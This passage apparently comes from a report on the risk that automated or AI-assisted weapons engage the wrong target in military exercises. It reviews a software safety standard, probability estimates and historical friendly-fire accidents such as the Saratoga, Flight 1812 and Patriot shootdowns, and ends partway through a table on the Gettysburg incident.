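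A committee settled on the one-in-a-million line, according to a 2005 briefing published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, so its origin is less scientific than it might seem. The number came from the munitions field, where it had seemed unattainable. It also means little unless it is specified as a risk per item lifetime, per hour of use or per encounter. If wrong engagements happened once per million encounters, a hundred of the three-party drills described above would still carry about a 1% chance of at least one wrong engagement.

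For software, the standard replaces probability with the amount of control the software has over the hardware, which assessors combine with severity. According to the standard, the chance of a single software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot come from historical data, because software is generally written for one application. The standard defines five control categories but gives no weapons as examples. The right-hand column shows where some weapons might belong.

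| Control category | What the software does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no chance for anyone to detect a fault and step in safely | An automatic gun whose crew cannot react in time |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays a warning on which an operator must act at once | The same gun against a slower target |
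| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups in either case | An AI-assisted weapon with separate identification checks |
| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but no accident follows if the operator does nothing | A display of past traffic in the area |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety information | A stores inventory |

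("Semi-autonomous" means something different here from its meaning in the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.)

Severity and control category together give an index from 1 to 5, which sets how much work the developers must do. Software in category 1 or 2 that could contribute to a death gets index 1. The developers must then analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. For category 3 software, they may skip the code analysis. If they leave any of the index 1 work undone, the programme must record a high risk, and its manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting that risk. The Department of Defense says explicitly that the index is not an assessment of risk. It also does not predict how many faults the developers will find.

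Adding a person who must approve each shot, together with independent backups, can therefore move an AI-assisted weapon's software into a category that requires less scrutiny. That is reasonable if the person and the backups catch errors. But if the operator approves whatever appears on the screen and the backups use the same bad data, the weapon has been analyzed less than an autonomous one and is hardly safer.

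There is a sound reason for leaving out a probability. According to a chapter on software reliability from the National Academies, a software fault is deterministic, so the same inputs give the same result every time. Engineers can test a thousand metal parts and quote a failure rate because nobody can predict exactly when each part will wear out, but a thousand copies of a program given the same input will all produce the same result. Chance enters through the inputs, that is, through which contacts turn up, at what angle and in what weather. The 1 in 1,000 in the worked example therefore depends on both the software and the exercise, and a new partner with unfamiliar boats can change it even if the code stays the same.

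Parts of the standard would suit exercises well. It covers "event risk", the risk of a particular hardware and software configuration during a particular event, such as a test or demonstration. One system may need several such assessments. The standard also calls for assessors to reconsider control categories when older software becomes part of a larger network of systems, which happens whenever ships in a drill link their radars. However, it is binding on American programmes but not on those of an ally.

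The standard may also change. The U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is an amended version of it. A Pentagon working group has since been considering whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt one from outside government, according to a 2024 NDIA briefing. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes work at an Army safety office to adapt risk assessment to AI.

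### What published estimates exist

No one seems to have published an estimate of how likely an autonomous or AI-assisted weapon is to attack the wrong target during an exercise. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues found that no framework existed for assessing these weapons' risks, even in war. They propose one adapted from climate science, in which risk depends on the hazard, who and what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and the safeguards used in response. Crowding mainly raises exposure. Their framework is qualitative, and they want a forum of interested parties to decide how much risk is tolerable.

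The closest available figures are for artillery shells hitting aircraft by chance. Holzmann (2009), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Rare Random Collisions in 3-Space*, a US Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, applied the gas model to artillery firing through airspace that friendly aircraft are using. Commanders normally keep the two apart, but the thesis cites exercises on the Korean peninsula as evidence that this is hard when a small airspace is congested. The alternative is to rely on "big sky, little missile", soldiers' term for the belief that a chance hit is too unlikely to worry about.

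Holzmann calculated the chance that a shell passes within 50 feet of the centre of at least one aircraft:

| Scenario | Chance of at least one near pass |
|---|---|
| Two attack jets cross one square kilometre in six seconds, under fire of two rounds a minute | 0.05% |
| Two surveillance drones circle the same square for ten minutes | 4.9% |
| Two helicopters, two drones and two jets circle over four square kilometres, under fire of five rounds a minute | 5.1% |

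The drones' risk is about a hundred times the jets', mainly because the drones stay about a hundred times as long. Uncrewed aircraft are often useful because they can loiter, so this part of the result probably applies to exercises too. Holzmann cites an earlier industry simulation that put the risk of such a hit at about 1%, but the simulation's report left out details such as the number of runs.

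Holzmann compares these figures with a 0.1% risk of incapacitating friendly ground troops. Under American doctrine, fire at that level of risk is "danger close", and a commander must accept responsibility for it. The comparison slightly overstates the risk to aircraft, since a shell that passes 50 feet away may do no damage. Holzmann concludes that keeping shells and aircraft apart is prudent.

The gunners aim at the ground and nobody mistakes an aircraft for an enemy, so none of this is an accidental engagement. The model also assumes that shells and aircraft neither seek nor avoid each other, whereas a weapon that selects targets steers towards whatever it has misidentified. Holzmann's figures can therefore help estimate how often things come close to each other, but not how often software or people then misidentify them.

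Holzmann also describes the simpler method of dividing past accidents by past opportunities. For wrong engagements in drills, this would require a count of how often live weapons came near friendly units without incident, and militaries do not seem to publish one. Even with such a count, accidents may be too rare to give a useful rate. False hostile calls would be easier to measure. In the worked example, a hundred drills produce an average of about ten false calls and a tenth of a wrong engagement, so a navy that logged false calls could learn its own rate long before anyone was hurt. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the exercises that revealed Patriot's identification problem tracked a similar measure, the percentage of aircraft positively identified.

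## What past exercise accidents show about machine and human causes

Navies don't publish how often their software mistakes a friend for an enemy in a drill, so the public record is a short list of exercises in which a weapon hit an unintended target, usually investigated because somebody died. Most were older automated weapons, such as radar-controlled guns and homing missiles, and none seems to have used machine learning. The cases are still useful because investigators had to decide how much blame belonged to the people and how much to the machine.

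### A drill that the missile crew took for real

People made nearly every decision in the accident aboard the American aircraft carrier USS Saratoga, which was in the Aegean in October 1992 for Display Determination, an annual NATO exercise. A phase in which the ships played opposing sides began at midnight on October 2. An officer in the combat direction centre, the room from which the crew controls the ship's weapons, decided to mark the start with a simulated missile attack on three "enemy" ships about three miles away, including the Turkish destroyer Muavenet. The Independent's *Human error blamed for US friendly fire tragedy* (1992) reported that nobody had planned to fire a real missile until the following week. Under the exercise rules, the carrier's Sea Sparrow missiles were supposed to stay in their canisters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Probe Points to Human Error*.

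The missile crew was never clearly told that this was a drill. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*, which draws on the US Navy's court of inquiry, reports that the officer who started the simulated attack at about 20:30 did not make sure that everyone taking part was briefed. Just after 23:30, a supervisor woke two petty officers who were sleeping beside the missile launcher's controls. From the supervisor's words, one of them thought at first that it was an exercise. Then a lieutenant telephoned with orders to find surface targets, and his urgent tone made both think it was real. Meanwhile, another sailor, also unbriefed, had taken over the console in the combat direction centre that connected the officers to the launcher.

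At 23:53 the console operator asked for permission to "arm and tune" the missiles. The operators had learned that crews use this phrase only when they expect to fire. The two officers supervising them did not know that, and gave permission. A petty officer at the launcher asked if this was the real thing. The console operator said it was, without checking with the officers in the same room. At 00:04 the launcher crew fired two missiles, which hit the Muavenet's bridge seventeen seconds later. When the console operator reported the launch, the reply was "I never said that this was real world, it's an exercise". The missiles killed five Turkish sailors, including the captain, and seriously injured 13.

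Early reports and the inquiry mostly agree on the cause. Within days, officials suspected human error rather than a malfunction. A month later, the Los Angeles Times article *Confusion Sparked Attack by Saratoga, Defense Sources Say* cited Pentagon sources who said sailors had mistaken a drill for a real attack. A retired Turkish officer suggested to The Independent that an anti-Turkish crew member might have deliberately aimed at the ship, but the court of inquiry traced the launch to a series of mistakes. It did not fault the two petty officers, who had followed orders.

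Human error does not fully explain the accident. The ship's communication circuits let the launcher crew speak to only one person in the combat direction centre, so nobody could correct that person's mistake. A petty officer paused to question the attack, but the only person who could answer knew no more than the petty officer did.

Saratoga's good record did not predict the accident. An inspector had rated its combat direction centre the best he had inspected on any carrier. The Sea Sparrow system had gone 17 years without a similar accident, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NAVY RESTRICTS MISSILE SYSTEM* (1992). But five years earlier, in the same exercise series, one of Saratoga's F-14 fighters had shot down a US Air Force RF-4C reconnaissance jet that was playing the enemy. The War Zone's *The bizarre story of how a Navy F-14 shot down* reports that both airmen escaped. Naval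 Safety Command attributes that accident, too, largely to assumptions and careless communication.

### Guns that shot down the tow plane

Ship crews often practise against missiles by firing at a target that an aircraft tows past on a long cable. A gun like Phalanx identifies threats mainly by their speed and whether they are heading for the ship. The tow plane meets both criteria and arrives before the target, so safety depends on keeping the gun from firing until the plane has passed.

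On September 17, 1994, the Taiwanese frigate Cheng Kung shot down a hired Learjet that was towing a target, killing the four civilians aboard. The ship was rehearsing for Taiwan's annual Han Kuang exercise while 3,000 invited civilians watched from the beach. The Learjet approached at 250 knots. Its operators had shortened the tow cable to 10,000 feet because of mountains near the coast, which put the target about 24 seconds behind the plane. The ship's Phalanx gun opened fire when the Learjet was still 3.9 seconds from the ship.

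The defence ministry's investigation blamed a series of human errors. The worst, in its view, was that the captain had not posted a lookout to confirm the plane's position by eye. Two officers who should have been following the plane or checking the gun's target had other jobs to do. Under the standard procedure, the ship's controller cleared the gun to fire only after the pilot reported being above the ship. That day the controller told the pilot to prepare, the pilot answered "OK, ready", and the weapons officer took this as the signal to activate the gun. The captain had ordered automatic engagement for fear of firing too late. Nobody was using the remote panel in the ship's combat centre, which had a button to disengage the gun.

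The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, added that the manufacturer's consultant had extended the gun's radar range that day at the navy's request. It also criticised the crew for resorting to manual control, which is hard to reconcile with the captain's order for automatic engagement. The public accounts don't resolve this conflict, so it is unclear which steps the crew had left to the machine.

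Less than two years later, a Japanese crew made a very similar mistake with the same kind of gun. The destroyer Yuugiri was taking part in RIMPAC 96, an exercise with 44 ships and 250 aircraft, according to The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake*. An American A-6E attack jet was towing a target about six feet long at 340 knots. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* describes the drill as a test of how quickly the crew could identify the jet, find the target behind it and fire. The gun hit the jet instead. Its engines caught fire, both airmen ejected, and the Yuugiri's crew pulled them out of the sea. One needed surgery for cuts to his face.

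After a Japanese ship shot down a U.S. Navy plane in 1996, suspicion first fell on the ship's gun. The Virginian-Pilot's *JAPAN ACCIDENTALLY DOWNS U.S. FIGHTER* (1996) quoted a Japanese official who thought a mechanical failure might be responsible, and other officials said the gun's programming should have prevented it from shooting down the plane. By October, Japan's inquiry had instead blamed the gunnery officer for ordering the gun to fire before the ship contacted the plane to confirm its position, and the captain for not noticing the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE* (1996).

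How bad that mistake was depends on the length of the cable. American officials said that the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, but a Japanese official said 100 metres. At 340 knots, the American figure would put the target about 23 seconds behind the jet, giving the gunnery officer plenty of time to wait. The Japanese figure would put it about half a second behind, so hardly anyone could have timed the order safely, and the fault would lie mainly with whoever planned the drill. The American figure is more plausible, because aircraft typically tow such targets as much as three miles behind them, according to The Seattle Times.

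Both inquiries were probably right that officers broke the rules, but either gun could hit the wrong aircraft without malfunctioning. An officer's early order explains why the Yuugiri's gun was firing at that moment, but not why it fired at a jet. A gunner aiming by eye in that day's clear weather might have noticed that the gun was pointed at a jet.

In an earlier Phalanx accident, the gun appears to have fired at the right target but hit a ship beyond it. On October 11, 1989, the American cargo ship USS El Paso was holding a gunnery drill with the assault ship USS Iwo Jima about 80 miles off Norfolk, Virginia. Projectiles or fragments from El Paso's Phalanx hit Iwo Jima, killing its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor. A common later account is that the gun shot down its target drone, then fired again at the falling wreck with Iwo Jima in the line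 of fire. If so, this would be the best exercise example of an automatic gun starting an attack its crew did not want, because a falling drone can still look like an incoming missile. But early news reports mentioned only unidentified objects from the gun, so this account is uncertain. Under the definition used here, the accident would count as collateral damage rather than an accidental engagement, since the gun never selected Iwo Jima as a target.

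### A missile that found an airliner

The deadliest exercise accident of this kind killed all 78 people aboard a passenger airliner, Siberia Airlines Flight 1812, on October 4, 2001. Ukrainian forces were firing air-defence missiles at a target drone from the coast of Crimea while the plane crossed the Black Sea from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M RA-85693, Thursday 4 October 2001*, an S-200 missile missed the drone, homed in on the airliner and exploded about 15 metres above it. BreakingNews.ie reported that the head of the Russian commission said the missile had flown 154 miles in 220 seconds.

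Early official statements were badly wrong. Ukraine's military said that its missile had destroyed itself as intended. The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also said the next day that the weapons in the exercise could not have reached the airliner's route. But searchers then found holes in the fuselage and what looked like parts of an S-200, and there were reports of traces of its explosive on the victims' clothing, according to Flight International. On October 12 a senior Ukrainian official conceded that an S-200 might have hit the airliner by accident, RFE/RL (2001) reported. (That report still referred to missiles from Ukrainian warships, although the launcher was on land.)

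Investigators said little about why the missile's seeker, the sensor in its nose, turned to an airliner. Felstead, in *Ukrainian missile was culprit in Black Sea shoot-down*, suggests that the missile failed to find the drone, flew on and detected a large object moving steadily at high altitude. Felstead describes the seeker as active, meaning that it transmits its own radar signal, but technical descriptions of the S-200 usually call it semi-active, meaning that it follows a ground radar's signal reflected off the target.

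How the airliner became the target depends on the type of seeker. An active seeker could have found it without help. A semi-active one would have needed the ground radar's beam to fall on the airliner, perhaps because the airliner was far behind the drone in roughly the same direction. The crew could then in principle have stopped the attack by switching off the beam, if they had understood what was happening during the flight of about three and a half minutes.

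What happened to the drone is also disputed. According to the official report, the S-200 missed it. American officials privately concluded that a different missile, an S-300, had already destroyed the drone, leaving the S-200 with nothing to hit. On their account, the S-200 should then have destroyed itself but did not, so there was a mechanical failure as well as a wrong choice of target.

Ukraine never fully accepted responsibility. It paid $200,000 for each victim but denied legal liability in its agreement with Israel, and in 2007 a Kyiv appeals court ruled that the military was not liable. The defence ministry had told the court that the missile's identification system would have kept it from hitting a Soviet-built airliner, but there is strong physical evidence against that claim.

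Of these cases, Flight 1812 comes closest to a machine selecting its own target. The crew fired at a drone, but the missile hit an airliner. The missile was still not an autonomous weapon, because people had chosen a specific target before launch. As in Scharre's comparison of weapons, the homing missile hit only one wrong target, but that one hit killed 78 people. Organisers seem to have relied on distance to keep the route safe, and Ukrainian officials later argued that the airliner had been too far away to be hit. Felstead puts the distance at 250 to 270 kilometres and the range of the newest version of the S-200 at 300 kilometres.

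### The gun that software did not control

On October 12, 2007, an anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla, a South African army training centre, fired on the soldiers beside it and killed nine of them. At first, the accident looked like a robot malfunction. The Register asked whether a software glitch was to blame in *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007).

The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament a more ordinary account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). He said eight 35-millimetre guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, to fire at ground targets. In electric mode, a computer limits how far the barrels can move, but that morning the guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and clamps it in position. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, it swung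 all the way to the left and fired 15 to 20 rounds along the row in under a second. Fifteen soldiers survived with injuries.

The software theory had come largely from Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to South African air-defence artillery. Young told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials in the 1990s and had heard of a manufacturer's warning that the guns were not designed for fully automatic control. His account was a reasonable lead for investigators, but it did not explain why a gun in manual mode would swing round.

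*Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reported that the board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. A connection had broken between the lever that selects the hand drive and the gearbox that turns the gun. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa about it.

Young was sure there had been negligence. He told Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, that the end-stops, which limit how far a gun can turn, seemed not to have been in place. They would have kept the gun from swinging towards the other crews and cut its power. This contradicts the conclusion of the board and the police that nobody had been negligent, but it is compatible with the finding about the broken pin, which can explain why the gun moved, because missing end-stops would explain only why it could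 move so far.

Even the number of shots is uncertain. According to an early IOL report, *9 killed in army horror*, the gun emptied two 250-round magazines. The minister put the figure at 15 to 20, Engelbrecht later said eight in two seconds, and The Register described a burst lasting an eighth of a second. Anyone citing Lohatla as evidence about autonomous weapons should be careful, because in the best available account no software selected anything, and the accident was a misfire under the definitions used here.

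### Shorter cases

The accidents in this table have less detailed public explanations, or simpler ones.

| Accident | What was planned | What happened | Harm | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish Harpoon, 1982 | A frigate's training manoeuvre, with a specialist checking the missile system after maintenance | An anti-ship missile launched although nobody had turned the launch key, and flew 34 km | No injuries; four empty cottages destroyed and about 130 buildings damaged | Technical malfunction; the specialist faced negligence charges, most of them later dropped |
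| Japanese F-15, 1995 | Air combat training | A Sidewinder missile from one fighter shot down another | One aircraft lost | Reports the next year said only that the missile went off accidentally |
| Taiwanese Hsiung Feng III, 2016 | A simulated firing drill on a patrol ship in port | A real anti-ship missile flew about 75 km and hit a fishing boat without exploding | One dead, three injured | Human error; a petty officer had selected combat mode instead of training mode |
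| Iranian Konarak, 2020 | A frigate's missile firing at a floating target | The missile hit the support ship Konarak, which had put the target in place | 19 dead, 15 injured | State media said the Konarak had stayed too close to the target |
| Indian missiles at Pokhran, 2023 | An army missile-firing exercise | Three surface-to-air missiles went astray and landed in fields | No casualties | Technical fault |

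The Taiwanese accident shows most directly why a training mode is a weak safeguard on its own, since one wrong setting turned a rehearsal into an attack. Nobody aboard had chosen a target in the ordinary sense, and the crew did not know they had begun an engagement. The missile hit a fishing boat, and if its seeker steered it there, as an anti-ship missile's seeker is designed to do, the machine completed the engagement.

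### Drone boats without a shot fired

None of these weapons could plan a route or work with other machines. The closest recent evidence on modern autonomy comes from two US Navy tests in 2025, in which nobody fired a weapon. In July, an autonomous boat stalled off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, according to a Reuters report that TRT World carried. Weeks earlier, an autonomous boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water, but was rescued.

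A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a mix of software failures and human error, including communication failures between the boats' own systems and other companies' autonomy software. The collision also involved a second manufacturer's boat. A coalition exercise has the same problem on a larger scale, because its systems come from many suppliers and have not operated together for long.

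These were collisions in tests, not engagements in exercises, and a single anonymous source is weak evidence about their causes. But the boats that collided included a GARC, the model that the Navy loaded with explosives and drove into an old warship at RIMPAC a year later. If a GARC with a live warhead accelerated unexpectedly beside a support boat, people could die even though no software had selected them as a target. Preventing accidental engagements is therefore not enough to make armed boats of this type safe.

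### Sorting the causes

The next table assigns each weapon accident a main cause, which takes some judgement because most had several. The table also includes a 2017 accident in which one Russian MiG-31 shot down another during live firing. According to The War Zone's *Russian MiG-31 Foxhound Shot Down Its Wingman During Disastrous Live Fire Exercise*, the manufacturer blamed the pilot, who it said should have known that the aircraft ahead was not the target drone. The manufacturer has an obvious interest in blaming the pilot.

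| Cause | Main cause in | Also contributed to |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion between drill and live firing | Saratoga's jet, 1987 (probably); Saratoga's missiles, 1992; Hsiung Feng III, 2016 | None clearly |
| A sensor picking the wrong object | Flight 1812, 2001 | Cheng Kung, 1994; Yuugiri, 1996; probably Hsiung Feng III, 2016 |
| A person firing or releasing the weapon too early | Cheng Kung, 1994; Yuugiri, 1996; MiG-31, 2017 (according to its maker) | None clearly |
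| Mechanical or technical fault | Harpoon, 1982; Lohatla, 2007; Pokhran, 2023 | Flight 1812, if its self-destruct failed |
| Poor separation | El Paso, 1989; Konarak, 2020 | Flight 1812, 2001; Lohatla, 2007 |
| Unclear | Japanese F-15, 1995 | |

Late human action was not the main cause of any of these accidents, though it may have contributed to some. No one in the Cheng Kung's crew was at the panel that could stop the gun, and a crew in Crimea might have been able to break off the missile's attack.

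Sorted this way, the list gives only limited support to the fear that a weapon will start a fight by itself. In nearly every case, a person had fired or released the weapon, or a part had broken. The possible exception is El Paso, if its gun really did attack the falling drone without a new order. Machines played a larger part once a weapon was active. In at least three cases, and probably four, the weapon hit something nobody had meant to attack because its sensor could not distinguish that object from the intended target.

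Better recognition software might therefore have prevented some of these accidents, as the US National Security Commission on AI argues. A gun that could distinguish a Learjet from a small towed target would have saved four lives in 1994. But better recognition would not have prevented the missile strike on the Muavenet, because the missiles hit the ship that the operators had selected. A perfect classifier would have correctly identified it as a warship playing the enemy.

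The Saratoga and Cheng Kung accidents can support either side of the argument about normal accidents. Several small lapses combined in each, much as Perrow's theory would predict. Yet each lapse was simple, and a briefing or a lookout would probably have prevented the accident. The view that the accidents were preventable seems stronger for these two ships because investigators understood their weapons, but it may not apply to machine-learning systems. Hindsight also makes almost any series of errors look easy to stop.

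The list also can't show whether multinational exercises are more dangerous. Only two of the 13 accidents, the Muavenet and Yuugiri cases, involved one country's forces hitting an ally's. Flight 1812 was a Russian airliner, and the other ten accidents each involved only one country. But militaries probably do most of their live firing alone, so two accidents between allies could still mean a higher rate per drill. None of the 13 involved one rival's forces hitting another's, perhaps because rivals rarely fire live weapons close together.

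Ranking causes by deaths would be misleading too. The 13 accidents killed 117 people, 78 of them aboard Flight 1812. If that missile had crossed an empty stretch of sea, a sensor selecting the wrong target would not be the main cause of any death in the table, and poor separation would rank first because of the deaths on the Konarak.

### Accidents that never reach the list

Public lists omit even some fatal accidents. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Navy Surface Ship Accidents Since World War II Resulting in Fatalities* includes accidents that killed one person, and it records a 1990 steam accident aboard Iwo Jima that killed ten, but it does not mention the navigator whom El Paso's gun killed in 1989. The list has headings for collisions, fires and explosions, and boat accidents, but none for ships hitting one another with their weapons. It also omits the Saratoga's missile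 launch, which is less surprising because the list states that it leaves out many accidents aboard carriers.

Inquiry reports can also stay secret. In January 2008, South African opposition politicians demanded the release of the completed report on Lohatla, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). The minister then announced the main findings. But according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, a later minister told parliament that the findings were sensitive, so the chief of the defence force would explain them to her in person if she asked. This secrecy makes Young's objection about the end-stops hard to check. After the Learjet accident, Taiwan's military refused to work with the civil aviation investigators who had come to help.

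The organisation that runs the inquiry often has a stake in its result. Blaming a gunnery officer lets a navy keep using its guns, while blaming a broken pin can shift attention from officers to a supplier. The number of accidents classed as "human" or "mechanical" therefore partly reflects who investigated them and what question they had to answer, though either finding may still be correct.

Harmless accidents are probably the most under-reported. Of the 13 accidents, seven killed someone and six did not. If the public hears about 90% of fatal accidents but only 10% of the others, the true totals would be about eight fatal and 60 non-fatal, and the non-fatal share would be 88% rather than 46%. These reporting rates are hypothetical, but there are signs that much goes unreported. Naval Safety Command says that the US Navy still sees near misses from the same kinds of problem that led to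 the Saratoga launch, but does not say how many.

More uncrewed systems could widen this gap. The Yuugiri accident made the front page because two airmen had to eject from a burning jet. If a ship's gun destroyed an ally's surveillance drone at the next RIMPAC, there would be no one to rescue and no family asking for an inquiry, and the two navies could settle it privately.

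## Whether a human supervisor can stop a wrong engagement in time

The best evidence on human supervision comes from investigations of mistakes in live operations, which sometimes show what the operators saw in the last minute before a weapon fired. Public accounts of exercise accidents rarely do, so none of the cases below happened in a drill. All three views of the danger depend on this evidence. Pessimists value a person who can stop the weapon, optimists count on trained crews, and those who worry most about rivals hope that somebody will pause before shooting back.

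Supervision also failed in these cases. There is usually no public inquiry when an operator rejects a wrong label and nothing happens, so the cases can show how supervisors fail but not how often.

### A minute to reject a wrong label

On the night of March 22–23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery's radar detected a British Tornado GR4 returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer compared the aircraft's speed, range, height and angle of descent with stored criteria and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The crew's screen showed the missile coming straight at the battery. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) interrogation, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that the aircraft was destroyed three minutes after it was classified.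 The crew had about sixty seconds to decide, according to a 2004 press report in the AI Incident Database.

The stored criteria were very broad because they had to cover missiles from all over the world, and an aircraft descending to land fitted them. The operators' check failed for a separate reason. Flight International reported a suspected power failure in the Tornado's IFF equipment, which had seemed to the aircrew to be working normally. The operators therefore had a hostile label and no IFF reply, which seemed to confirm each other.

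The missing transponder reply was weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed. Suppose that for every real anti-radiation missile, 500 friendly aircraft fit the missile criteria, and that 1 friendly transponder in 100 fails. Five friendly aircraft would then fit the criteria and not reply for every real missile, so a crew that followed the procedure exactly would be wrong five times out of six.

Another unit might have told the crew that a Tornado was on its way home. But parts of the battery's communications equipment were still in transit to the Gulf, so it was operating in what Flight International calls "autonomous mode", which here means that the battery was cut off from the units around it, not that the machine fired by itself. People made the decision, with almost no information except the machine's output.

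The British and American inquiries stressed different causes. US Central Command concluded that the transponder failure led to the misidentification and that the crew followed existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the transponder was one of several contributory factors. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* also lists Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and crew training. The two accounts are compatible, and the rules need to change if a crew can follow all of them and still kill two allies.

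### The order that launched a missile

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how a second shootdown followed early that April, even though commanders had changed the rules after the Tornado was shot down. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, later led the US Army's internal work on keeping Patriot operators vigilant. Commanders had left the computers in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then choose a target but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready, which was meant to give people a second look.

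Then radar interference produced a false track, and the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire, wanting only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached the missile's expected position, it turned on its seeker to search for the missile, but it found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

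This engagement was more fully accidental than the first, because the officer had not yet decided to fire at anything, whereas the people who fired on the Tornado meant to hit whatever was behind the symbol on their screen. The standby rule probably did no harm, since the system would presumably have fired at the false track without it. The rule failed because it relied on one person remembering, under pressure, which mode other people's equipment was in.

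Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight. An Army board thought the officer should have done so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers that unfair and a clear case of hindsight bias, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit a jet.

The Air Force then took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so in Hawley's view this took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. That safeguard could have led to many deaths in a war, but it would do very little harm in most exercises.

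### Why the crews trusted the machine

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Hardly anything friendly flies there, and in a nuclear war people would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower, among airliners and returning fighters. The Army therefore instructed crews not to use the automatic mode when it first fielded Patriot in 1984.

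In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired ballistic missiles that were too fast for people to handle step by step, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was very pleased with the result. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. Hawley says the Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. He had warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper. Twelve years later, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation read the paper and told him it had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

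In 2004 the general in charge of air defence asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. They check it less as its successes add up, and because they aren't controlling anything, they lose track of the situation. When something odd happens, they have to work out what is going on before they can judge whether to step in, and Patriot operators may have a minute to do both.

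The crews' training had not prepared them for that minute. An Army briefing quoted by Government Executive says that for twelve years control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills needed to track aircraft had declined. The Army's board criticised the training for its rote drills. Crews learned to carry out the steps of an engagement quickly, but seldom practised deciding whether the computer was wrong.

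Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. If so, whether a weapon counts as supervised depends partly on how well the crew on duty is trained, and two allies with identical Patriots may not supervise them equally well.

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot had been given too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. Hawley is less confident that a larger role for operators would help, because he thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He doesn't want to abolish automatic modes either. If dozens of ballistic missiles arrive at once, an operator with too little trust in the system can be as dangerous as one with too much.

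This is one insider's testimony, Hawley has an interest in having been right, and there is no comparison group of better-trained crews. But he made the prediction eleven years before the accidents. After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the system's labels and added more checks on decisions to fire. According to Hawley, as of 2017 the same kinds of mistake still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

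Having operators trust their machines less would not be enough, because crews can also make mistakes when the machine is right. The crew of USS Vincennes reported a climbing airliner as descending, although their computer had the right data. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and they fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The Patriot crews, in contrast, believed a machine that was wrong. A supervisor therefore has to know whether the machine is right in each case.

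### Gettysburg

When the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets one night, its captain made the decision to shoot. The cruiser was responsible for defending the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts from air attack in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen, were attacking ships with missiles and drones. The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation on December 4, 2025.

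On the evening of December 21, 2024, the carrier's jets struck targets in Yemen. The Houthis fired back sooner than the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The reassignment surprised the cruiser's captain, who called superiors to voice concern, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). As the last jets came home, observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

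The crew had several ways to recognise a returning jet, but all of them had problems. The table draws on Air Force Times and on The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

| Source of information | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| IFF | Intermittent faults left replies out of date, missing from the display or unmatched with other tracking data |
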